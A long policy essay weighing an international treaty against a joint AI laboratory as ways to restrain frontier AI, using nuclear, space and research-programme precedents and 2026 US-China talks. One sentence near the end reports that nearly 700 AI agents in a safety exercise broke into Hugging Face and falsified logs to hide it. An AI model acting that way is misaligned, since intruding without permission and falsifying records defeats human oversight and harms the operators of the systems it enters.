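North Korea was twice promised nuclear power reactors but never received any. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, the year the Soviet Union agreed to help it build one, but construction never began. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two from an international consortium, and the freeze lasted about eight years. The consortium started construction only in 2002 and stopped the next year, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North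 Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The reactors were very late and North Korea was also cheating, so each side could blame the other. A joint AI laboratory that promised benefits years in advance would risk the same dispute.

Even when the IAEA has withdrawn help, the loss has sometimes been too small to change a state's behaviour. In 2007, following UN sanctions, it froze or restricted 22 of its 55 technical projects with Iran. Iran continued to enrich uranium, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear programme.

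Suppliers have also weakened their own conditions. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement to accept inspections at all its nuclear sites (Carnegie Endowment, 2013), although India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States had pressed for the exemption. Gibbons (2021) finds little evidence that Russia and China push their customers to accept the strictest inspections. Both agreed to help Egypt with its nuclear power plans even though Egypt had refused the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

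### Research programmes used as leverage

In other cases, governments have tied access to a research or technology programme to conduct or to the settlement of a dispute.

| Case | What the other side wanted | What was on offer or at risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Acceptance of international control over dangerous nuclear work | A share in peaceful nuclear technology | The Soviet Union refused and tested a bomb in 1949 |
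| Intelsat, from 1964 | No competing commercial satellites | Satellite technology and launches | Europe held back until it had its own rocket |
| Space station, 1993 | Limits on Russian exports of missile technology | A partnership and about $400 million | Russia changed one major contract, but help to Iran continued |
| EU research funding, Switzerland, 2014–16 | Free movement for Croatian workers | Full membership of the programme | Switzerland agreed |
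| Horizon Europe, Switzerland, 2021–25 | A new framework for relations with the EU | The same | Switzerland negotiated a new package |
| Horizon Europe, United Kingdom, 2021–23 | A settlement over trade rules in Northern Ireland | The same | The two sides reached a settlement |
| CERN, 2022–24 | No specific demand; a response to the invasion of Ukraine | Russian institutes' access to CERN | The war continued |

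### The Baruch Plan

The first proposal for sharing nuclear technology was closer to a joint laboratory than the Non-Proliferation Treaty was. In early 1946, advisers led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer prepared a plan for the American government under which an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, while countries could do safer work under licence. The authority would also do its own nuclear research, partly so that its staff would know enough to recognise cheating.

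Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added a provision that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Within days, the Soviet Union proposed that states ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and settle the controls later. Neither government was willing to go first, and the talks had failed by the end of the year.

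*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world and had been losing trust in each other since early 1945. By mid-1946 American officials had given up whatever hope they had in the plan. The episode is a poor test of whether offering research can persuade states to show restraint, because one side hardly expected the other to accept.

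The Soviet Union also needed the offer less than Washington supposed. It had its own bomb project and spies inside the American one, and its first bomb closely copied an American design.

British scientists helped build the American atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress barred the US government from sharing nuclear secrets, even with allies. Britain then built its own weapons, testing an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 the United States resumed sharing, after Congress changed the law to allow more cooperation with allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons. Losing access encouraged Britain to develop the technology itself, which then helped it regain access.

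### Intelsat

Forethought describes the rise and decline of Intelsat, a satellite organisation that gave its members good reasons to use a shared system. The United States could also discourage rival systems because other Western countries depended on it for large rockets. From 1965, its policy was to withhold technology that would help them build competing communications satellites.

The United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and West German satellite, on condition that the two countries use it only for experiments. They accepted, and Symphonie was launched in 1974 and did not compete commercially with Intelsat. But the condition strengthened the argument for a European rocket. That rocket, Ariane, first flew in 1979, and Europe could then launch satellites without American permission.

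The threat therefore worked for a few years, but it also encouraged Europe to make such threats ineffective. Governments might respond to conditions on access to AI research by building their own laboratories, although most would struggle to match a frontier model.

### Russia and the space station

In 1991 a Soviet space company agreed to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them. The United States argued that the deal broke the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict exports of missile technology. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on the company and on India's space agency.

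The American government also wanted Russia to join its space station, both for Russia's experience and to employ engineers who might otherwise sell their skills to countries such as Iran. In July 1993 Russia agreed to supply India with finished engines but withhold the manufacturing technology. Two months later it promised to follow the export rules, and the American and Russian governments announced plans for a joint station. The United States would pay about $400 million, mostly for flights to the Russian station Mir and related work. Russia joined the control regime in 1995.

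This is probably the clearest success among these cases, because the demand was specific and Russia changed a contract it had already signed. But it is unclear how much the space station mattered by itself, since Russia also wanted the money, an end to sanctions and a chance to launch American satellites. India had to develop its own version of the engine, which first flew successfully in 2014.

The arrangement was less effective after Russia joined. In 1998 and 1999 the United States imposed sanctions on Russian institutes that it accused of helping Iran's missile programme. In 2000 Congress barred most new payments to Russia for the International Space Station unless the president certified that Russia was working to stop such help.

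After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA depended on Russian Soyuz capsules to carry its astronauts to the International Space Station, and in 2005 Congress relaxed the law so that NASA could keep buying seats. From 2011 to 2020, Soyuz was the only way for American astronauts to reach the station. The partnership has survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If a joint AI laboratory relied on one member for its chips or computing centres, the other members would find it just as hard to suspend that member.

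### Horizon Europe

The European Union's research programmes let scientists in different countries apply for shared funding. Some countries outside the EU can take part as associates, and they normally pay to do so. The current programme, Horizon Europe, has a budget of about €95 billion for 2021 to 2027.

Switzerland has twice lost full access to the EU's research programme. In February 2014 its voters approved limits on immigration, and the government then declined to sign an agreement extending free movement to workers from Croatia, which had just joined the EU. In response, the EU limited Switzerland to partial association with the programme, but offered full association from 2017 if it ratified the Croatian agreement. Switzerland ratified it in December 2016 and became fully associated two weeks later.

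The Swiss case closely resembled the access model, with a clear condition, a deadline and a way to regain access. Switzerland might have given in anyway, because breaking with free movement also endangered its access to the European market. But the research programme gave universities and companies a reason to press their government for a settlement before the deadline.

In May 2021 Switzerland ended negotiations over a general agreement with the EU, and the EU then excluded it from association with Horizon Europe, its research programme. Swiss researchers could still join many projects with Swiss funding, but they could not lead them, and they lost access to some of Europe's most prestigious grants. The Swiss government funded replacement grants, which reduced the financial loss but did not let researchers compete with others across Europe. The two sides began negotiating a new package in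 2024, and in November 2025 they signed an agreement restoring Switzerland's place in the programme. The package also covered subjects such as electricity and food safety, so research was only part of what Switzerland gained.

The British case is similar. After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom agreed in principle to join Horizon Europe, but the EU delayed its entry during a dispute over trade rules for Northern Ireland. The two sides settled that dispute in February 2023, and the United Kingdom joined the programme in January 2024. British leaders had much stronger reasons to settle than access to Horizon Europe, including restoring government in Northern Ireland and avoiding a trade war. During the delay, the British government guaranteed funding for researchers who won European grants and drew up plans for a domestic alternative.

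Excluding countries with strong science also hurt the EU's own researchers, and some of them campaigned to let Switzerland and the United Kingdom back in, which made the exclusion harder to sustain. All three disputes involved friendly governments that wanted a settlement and were not being asked to give up anything vital to their security, so the outcomes are weak evidence of how states would respond to a demand to stop military AI research.

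### CERN and Russia

Russia had observer status at CERN and a cooperation agreement with it, but was never a member. Russian institutes helped build and run CERN's experiments. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, CERN's governing council suspended Russia's observer status and later decided not to renew the agreement, which expired on 30 November 2024. About 500 scientists with ties to Russian institutes lost access. CERN lost a planned Russian contribution of about 40 million Swiss francs to an upgrade of its main accelerator.

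The council kept its agreement with an international institute near Moscow, and some Russian scientists had already moved to institutes in other countries. The council also waited for its agreement with Russia to expire, so the full break came almost three years after the invasion.

Nobody could reasonably have expected this to end the war. A government willing to accept enormous casualties and economic sanctions would not withdraw its army so that a few hundred physicists could keep working at CERN. In the earlier condition for compliance, L was tiny compared with G. CERN's members were mainly refusing to cooperate with a state whose conduct they condemned. That is a defensible reason for exclusion, but it doesn't test whether a well-designed threat can prevent a violation.

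### Sharing nuclear safety methods with rivals

A joint AI laboratory would also have to decide which research it could safely share. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied a similar question in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), which compares American attempts to help other nuclear powers prevent accidents and unauthorised use of their weapons. The United States had an interest in helping even its enemies, because an accidental Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities.

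Ding found that sharing safeguards depended heavily on the technology as well as on willingness. A country can explain a simple safeguard in a speech or a short meeting. In 1962, for example, an American official publicly described electronic locks that stop anyone from setting off a weapon without a code, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt the idea. More complex safeguards are built into the weapon, so experts have to work together for a long time to transfer them, and each side may learn how the other's weapons work and where they are vulnerable.

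Scientists who already knew and trusted one another could sometimes overcome this problem. American and Russian weapons laboratories built such relationships in the 1990s and worked together to protect warheads and nuclear material. A similar programme with China ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan training and equipment to guard its weapons but did not share its most advanced locks. Pakistani officials also feared that American devices might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

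US cooperation with China later resumed in a safer area, nuclear security, and in 2016 the two countries opened a joint training centre near Beijing. But NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

The same distinction applies to AI safety. Researchers can publish a test for dangerous abilities that a rival can use without seeing the researchers' models. But researchers may be unable to teach a method for controlling a particular frontier model without revealing how that model works. This makes it harder to offer access as an incentive to join an agreement, because the research that is safest to share is often the hardest to restrict to members.

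## What dangers does each approach leave open?

An agreement that deters most cheating could still fail, because states outside it can keep developing AI and a member can lawfully leave with everything it has learned. An agreement can also create new dangers, such as an attack on the wrong data centre or a joint laboratory that speeds up the research its members wanted to slow.

### Outsiders, and researchers who move abroad

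A treaty slows only its members. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them led by people who dismissed safety concerns. If only the careful countries join, the least careful developers will do the most dangerous work. MIRI accepts that one reckless outsider could undo everyone else's restraint.

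Most of those projects would have too few chips to matter, and MIRI wants to keep it that way. If the United States, China and their close allies all belonged, no outsider could make the most advanced chips, and outsiders' existing chips would gradually fail or become obsolete. Members would also check who was using their data centres, to stop outsiders from renting access to chips they weren't allowed to buy.

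But such controls tend to weaken. During the Cold War, Western countries restricted exports to communist states through a strict committee called CoCom, and after it ended they replaced CoCom with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. Emery‑Xu and colleagues conclude from this that controls need more upkeep as the danger seems to recede. A treaty that prevented a catastrophe would make its own chip ban look unnecessary, and chipmakers would press for permission to sell. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has already loosened its controls several times, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

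Members can also move forbidden work abroad. A company in one country might hire a researcher in a second, who operates chips in a third. Scher and colleagues use this example to explain why their draft makes each government responsible for any part of a project that takes place on its territory. If all three countries are members, any of them can stop the work. If only the first is a member, its government can punish the company but can't search the data centre in the third.

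A research ban also gives some scientists a reason to emigrate, and MIRI expects that even a few of them could greatly strengthen the programme of a country outside the treaty. MIRI proposes discouraging experts from travelling to such countries, threatening them with arrest if they do banned research there, and paying for them to move into safer work. The payments have a precedent in the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

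The payments seem more promising than the threats, because an emigrant who never comes home has little to fear from a court there. They would also be affordable, since paying 5,000 researchers $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, about a quarter of the projected price of one leading computing cluster in 2028. Some people would still leave because they wanted to build the technology. A joint laboratory could offer them legal work at the frontier, which a treaty banning such work could not.

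### Small clusters that become dangerous

Under the MIRI draft, an owner could keep up to sixteen H100s undeclared. Those chips would need about 990 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, training an equally capable model on those chips would take about four years by the treaty's fifth year and about five months by its seventh. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run people will probably be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

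MIRI replies that a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. This is plausible, because the threefold figure comes from a period when thousands of researchers had enormous clusters to experiment on. Progress should slow if most of those researchers are forbidden to continue.

Scher and colleagues also worry that approaches other than deep learning, the method behind today's models, might need so little computation that a limit on chips would not catch them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes lowering its compute threshold over time, but concedes that such a threshold may eventually become unworkable. Either design would therefore delay dangerous AI development, but nobody can say for how long.

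Some small AI systems are already dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe researchers at a small drug company in North Carolina who used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they found 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted would be far more toxic. The MIRI draft would not restrict this kind of work, because it deliberately exempts drug discovery.

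### Leaving after a build-up

A state's breakout time is the time it needs to go from breaking an agreement to having the forbidden technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that inspections are useful only if the other members can discover a violation and stop it within that time.

Scher and colleagues' proposal would let members keep their chips, so the breakout time could be very short. A member with a million H100s in declared data centres could match Grok 4's training run in about six days. They considered dismantling the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the more permissive version so people could keep using existing AI, and trusted that inspections and political will would be enough.

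One proposed middle course is for members to put important data centres in third countries that could seize or destroy the chips if the owner withdrew. This would lengthen the breakout time without members giving up their chips. But few governments would accept that dependence on a foreign state.

A treaty might also make its own collapse more dangerous by keeping rivals close together. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that without limits, one developer might get so far ahead that the others gave up, leaving it with less reason to cut corners. A cap holds the leader back while the others catch up. In the earlier model of two bitter rivals, shrinking the leader's advantage from 0.45 to 0.09 raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 90 per cent. If a treaty narrowed the gap in this way and then failed, the race that followed would be more dangerous than the one before it, unless the pause had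 produced much better safety methods.

Members of a joint laboratory have more to lose by leaving, but they can also take more with them. The temptation to leave would be greatest just after a breakthrough, when a member already had the result and might expect to wait years for another.

### When enforcement leads to war

Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, the 1998 bombing campaign against Iraq's weapons programmes and the June 2025 attacks on Iran as precedents for attacking a dangerous programme. The United States and Israel reportedly used Stuxnet, which was discovered in 2010, to destroy Iranian uranium centrifuges. But neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The United States and China do, so an attack on a data centre in either country would be far more dangerous.

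The attacker might also target the wrong site. Suppose five of 100 suspicious sites contain real projects, and an intelligence service recognises 80 per cent of the real ones but wrongly accuses 5 per cent of the others. It would accuse about nine sites, and roughly five of them would have no project. Under the MIRI draft, a single member with "credible evidence" could act on such an accusation.

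Rendall and colleagues describe other ways AI could make a crisis harder to control. Governments can't measure a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles, so two states might each expect to win a war. One state might not know that the other had already broken into its computers. Fear that AI could help a rival find submarines or shoot down missiles might also encourage a government to strike first. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, is less worried, because he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

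The treaty relies on the threat of attack to deter violations, and on members' promise not to retaliate if a state carries out that threat. The promise might restrain a small state with a few data centres, but a nuclear power could declare that the attack had not met the treaty's conditions and retaliate anyway.

The threat may also fail if members discover a secret project and doubt that they can stop it. MIRI acknowledges that they might then abandon the treaty and join the race. Members of a joint laboratory can act before that point by suspending a suspected state's access while they investigate, but this doesn't help against a state that no longer needs the access.

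An uncontrolled race could also lead to war. Rendall and colleagues criticise an American strategy of reaching superintelligence first and then persuading or forcing China to accept safety rules. They point out that China might attack before the United States succeeded. The treaty therefore replaces some of the existing risk of war with a different risk of war, and which risk is larger depends on how many governments would be willing to defy the treaty.

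### Research that leaks or is carried home

A joint laboratory would have to protect its secrets from its own members as well as from outsiders. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* cites the Manhattan Project as evidence that this is possible, since the American military kept the nature of its atomic bomb programme secret while employing 130,000 people at its peak. The public may not have known, but the Soviet government did, because it had spies inside the project.

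Knowledge also spreads without theft. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory the company opened in China in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced AI research. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Scientists who had worked in a joint laboratory would likewise take their experience home, whatever their contracts said.

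A leak of a model's weights would be permanent, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the developer could not make people with copies install safety fixes. One leak could give outsiders the benefit that members had accepted limits to get.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Limiting the laboratory to safety research would not entirely solve this problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common safety technique, uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. This can make the model less likely to produce harmful answers, but it can also make it better at following instructions. MAGIC's proposers concede that its work on safer designs carries the same risk.

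Bucknall and colleagues write that joint research could hurt a leading state by advancing AI everywhere, so that the leader no longer has the new ability to itself, or by helping a rival catch up. They also warn that testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may reveal secret information about such weapons, and that a partner could hide a backdoor in jointly developed software.

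Some researchers conclude that verification and shared safety protocols may be the best subjects for joint work. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests despite their rivalry. Research on verification and safety would help any AI treaty, but it would do little to attract a government that wanted better medicines or a stronger economy.

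Rendall and colleagues would share more, arguing that no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so each has a reason to give away any method that would prevent this, even if wider cooperation fails. The argument is persuasive for methods that only make AI easier to control, but if a method also makes AI more useful, a government would have to guess whether sharing it would make its rival safer or just help it advance faster.

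### A joint programme that speeds up the race

A joint laboratory that pooled money, chips and researchers could bring dangerous AI closer, whatever its founders intended. Members would expect results for their contributions, and if the laboratory competed with companies, it would have to keep up with them to remain useful. Those companies might also benefit if scientists left and took the laboratory's discoveries with them.

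There are reasons to expect an international AI laboratory to progress slowly. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, an international fusion project whose members include several rival powers, was nine years behind schedule by 2025, with private companies on track to overtake it. Strict security would slow an AI laboratory further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that the necessary precautions would shock people used to working in AI companies and make it harder to recruit and keep them.

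A slow laboratory would fall behind the companies and lose its influence over its members unless it had a legal monopoly, as MAGIC would.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a large enough coalition might get so far ahead that even great powers would stop trying to compete. That could end the race without much inspection. But the coalition would first have to build its lead, probably by advancing as fast as it could, and it would do so before anyone knew how to control the systems it was building.

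### Power in the hands of the host

A laboratory that controlled the most capable AI would be worth capturing. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that one state, or a few, might take control of it and shut out the rest. They expect poorer countries in particular to hesitate to trust rich ones with so much power.

The host state would have the easiest opportunity to lock its partners out of a joint AI project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a project among American allies with computing clusters in the United States and American security agencies guarding the buildings, networks and staff. In a serious quarrel, the American government could shut its allies out whatever the founding treaty said. The paper suggests the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft programme, as a possible analogy, because the United States gets the advanced capabilities first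 and its allies have more limited access. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator within the United States.

One safeguard would be to require several governments to approve each training run with a digital key. This would stop a host from secretly training a new model, provided it couldn't bypass the lock. But the members would have to understand the lock well enough to trust it, and Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that this knowledge might help one of them tamper with it.

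As a cruder safeguard, they also suggest building the laboratory where any major power could destroy it with conventional weapons. The threat might stop the host from seizing the laboratory. But it would not protect a country without long-range missiles, and bombing the building would not recover a model that somebody had already copied.

A treaty that bans superintelligence avoids this concentration of power but creates another, by giving governments new authority to track researchers and monitor computers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse this authority, but they reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people might control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. The comparison favours the treaty if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, people would live under surveillance for a long time before they saw the benefit.

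### Excluded states that form a rival bloc

Outsiders who can't join a programme have a reason to build their own. Europe developed its own rocket after the United States put conditions on satellite launches, and an AI laboratory that excluded China could have the same effect. MIRI reports that China is already trying to reproduce each step in making advanced chips, although progress is slow. A permanent ban on buying these chips would give China a stronger reason to continue.

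The rival bloc might also be less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a state with less computing power may be unwilling to accept the delay and expense of safety measures when it feels threatened. Limiting such a state's chip supply without stopping its AI development could therefore make an accident more likely.

Rendall and colleagues do not think China is obviously racing to build superintelligence, at least in public, but they fear that American talk of a race could push it into one. An American-led laboratory that presented itself as a way to beat China would carry the same risk. As a first step, they recommend bringing Chinese experts into existing international discussions of AI safety.

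MAGIC would try to prevent rival blocs by promising from the start that every country could take part. Another option is to let outsiders use finished models over the internet, which might satisfy a country that mainly wanted better public services. This access would probably not satisfy China, because China's rivals could still cut it off.

### Open-weight models close behind the frontier

The reward for joining a laboratory shrinks each time open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up with the frontier.

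The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models, whose weights are not released, are less than a year ahead of the best open ones, and that the gap narrowed during 2025. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) gives a common estimate of six months to a year, though it considers open models noticeably less useful for theoretical physics. In *Archi* (2026), a test of AI assistants for a particle physics experiment, the best open model fell short of GPT-5.5 but matched GPT-5.3, which had come out about four months earlier.

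Open models are also cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer's estimate that an hour of coding help costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. It finds no visible tendency for closed models to pull away from open ones.

In the earlier example of a ten-state club, the laboratory's research is worth 6 to each state if all ten join, and a state needs at least 4 to make up for its restraint. If free models replaced more than a third of the research's value, no state would gain by joining. In the example with a 0.4 chance of detection, a state would gain by cheating once free models replaced only about a fifth of that value.

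A laboratory could respond by offering things that people can't download, such as computing time or help from its engineers. Even a lead of a few months may be valuable, because if a new model can find weaknesses in a power grid, members could repair their own grids before attackers had a similar tool. But a government that only wanted an AI system to translate documents or answer taxpayers' questions might be content with a free one.

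A limit on training would help protect the laboratory's lead, because developers in member states could no longer publish ever stronger models. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can already download, used about four and five times as much training compute, respectively, as the MIRI draft would allow. The treaty would stop their developers from training successors on the same scale.

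### Broad membership and tight security

Limits on AI work best when every capable country accepts them, but if an agreement attracts members by sharing secret research, each new member makes that research harder to protect.

Suppose each member of a joint laboratory independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious leak in any year. The chance of at least one such leak in a year is about 10 per cent with five members and about 45 per cent with thirty. Keeping membership down to five would make leaks less likely, but the limits would not bind the other 25 countries, and any of them might start its own project.

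To address this conflict, the MAGIC proposal would open the moratorium to every country but restrict the most advanced work to a few researchers. This is probably the best available compromise, but it reduces the reward for most members. They would also have to trust reports from a laboratory whose most sensitive work they could not see.

The compromise works least well for rivals. China's participation would strengthen the limits more than almost any other country's, but American officials would be especially reluctant to let Chinese scientists see their most advanced methods. If the laboratory kept China out of the inner group, China would gain little from membership that it couldn't produce itself. Letting China in would require the United States to accept that some of its secrets might help a competitor.

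The table compares each design with a world that has no agreement.

| Danger | Treaty model | Access model |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders keep developing AI | Reduced, if members control the chip supply | Reduced for states that need the laboratory; unchanged for those that don't |
| Researchers and projects move abroad | Made worse, because a ban gives them a reason to leave | Reduced, because the laboratory offers legal work at the frontier |
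| Small clusters become dangerous | Reduced while the research ban holds | Made worse if the laboratory's better algorithms leak |
| A state leaves and races ahead | Made worse, because the others have held back | Made worse, because it also takes research with it, though it loses future access |
| A dispute leads to an attack | Made worse if members may use force on weak evidence | Reduced, because members can suspend access first |
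| Research leaks | Reduced, because there is less frontier research to steal | Made worse, because more countries have access |
| Safety findings raise capability | Reduced, because nobody may apply them to very large models | Made worse, because sharing spreads them |
| AI advances faster | Reduced by limits on training and research | Made worse if the laboratory competes with companies; reduced if it has a monopoly and moves slowly |
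| A few people gain too much power | Reduced, because nobody may build the strongest systems, though governments gain powers of surveillance | Made worse, because one laboratory and its host control them |
| Excluded states form a rival bloc | Made worse if chip bans push them to build their own industry | Made worse if the laboratory excludes a major power; reduced if it admits one |
| Open-weight models come close to the frontier | Reduced, because members stop training stronger ones, but old copies remain | Unchanged unless members also limit training, and the reward for joining shrinks |

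## Could governments accept either approach, or a mix of the two?

No government has yet accepted binding limits on training advanced AI, and no joint laboratory offers frontier research in return for restraint. By December 2026, governments had agreed on much less: a treaty about human rights, talks between Washington and Beijing, and deals that give a country AI chips in exchange for promises that have little to do with dangerous AI.

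### The treaty that already exists

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires its parties to make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party can choose to apply the same duties to other companies or address the risks they create in another way. Governments must assess how AI systems affect people's rights, give those people a way to complain, and consider banning uses they judge incompatible with human rights. They report to a conference of the parties, which cannot send inspectors or impose fines.

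The convention does not cover national defence, parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it exempts most research until a system is ready for use. A government could therefore train the most powerful model in the world in a military laboratory without breaching the convention. The United States signed it in 2024, under President Biden, but China took no part in negotiating it.

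### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump and President Xi met three times in 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Chinese officials said the two countries would pursue a dialogue on AI. But four months later, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) found little progress.

At their second meeting, in Washington in September, the U.S. and Chinese governments promised to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't confine the talks to systems smarter than people. The White House did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have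 to disclose.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that the channel would first require each government to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on a threshold for passing reports to each other, and probably employ technical staff to handle the reports. An AI agent getting into computers in the other country without permission would be a likely trigger. In a similar incident during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

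A channel for governments to report AI incidents to each other falls far short of verification, because each government decides what to report. But a government that collected incident reports from its own companies would have built part of what a treaty requires, without admitting foreign inspectors.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Xi and Biden had made a much narrower promise in 2024, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has a way to check whether the other is keeping the new agreement.

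China's account of the Shenzhen meeting included a pledge of more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, though their officials would still have to decide what the guardrails were. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said both sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)). Such an exchange would be a modest first step towards the shared tests that Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty depends on.

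Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be near the most the relationship allows. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

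### What the two governments say they would accept

Trump has rejected the main idea behind each approach. He rejected limits in September, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also rejected sharing, saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at a year or more, longer than the estimates of four to nine months described earlier. His refusal to share is what Stafford and Trager's model would predict, since a leader in the model stops sharing when it thinks it is far ahead. Better evidence of a smaller lead might weaken his objection to sharing, but it might also make him more determined to race.

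A treaty would face a further obstacle in the United States, because ratification needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make less formal agreements alone, but the next president can drop them.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, argues against a treaty on practical grounds. He told Fox News that, unlike in the Cold War, "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He considers China very unlikely to join a global agreement (Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*) and expects it to race ahead if American companies pause (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

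The United States did not trust the Soviet Union much either. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that Soviet objections to inspections held up arms control for years, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, seismographs and spies. The same methods would find the largest data centres today, but they could miss a hidden site with tens of thousands of chips. Sacks therefore has a strong point against a treaty with thresholds as low as MIRI's, but a weaker one against one that covered only training runs too big to hide.

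He also tells companies that fear their own models to slow down by themselves. That would be good advice if a company suffered all the harm from a disaster. As he says, lawsuits and lost customers give it some reason for caution, but a company that slows down alone gives its competitors an advantage, which is the problem the households had with their lamps.

Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). These statements commit China to very little. An account linked to Chinese state media was more specific before the September summit, writing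 that substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules applied to its own companies.

The United States has not met that condition. Six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page safety accord at the White House. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nothing in it legally compels the companies to change their behaviour, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

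The heads of the leading companies have called for stronger measures than their government wants. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, according to The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*. Altman and Hassabis have also called for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Amodei has called for enforceable red lines.

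Amodei would like the United States and China eventually to agree on a speed limit for AI, though he expects this to be very difficult. He also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Each policy makes sense by itself, but it is hard to persuade Beijing to accept both. China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called his essay a Cold War playbook. Washington could offer to ease the chip restrictions as part of a deal, but those restrictions are also a large part of why China doubts its motives.

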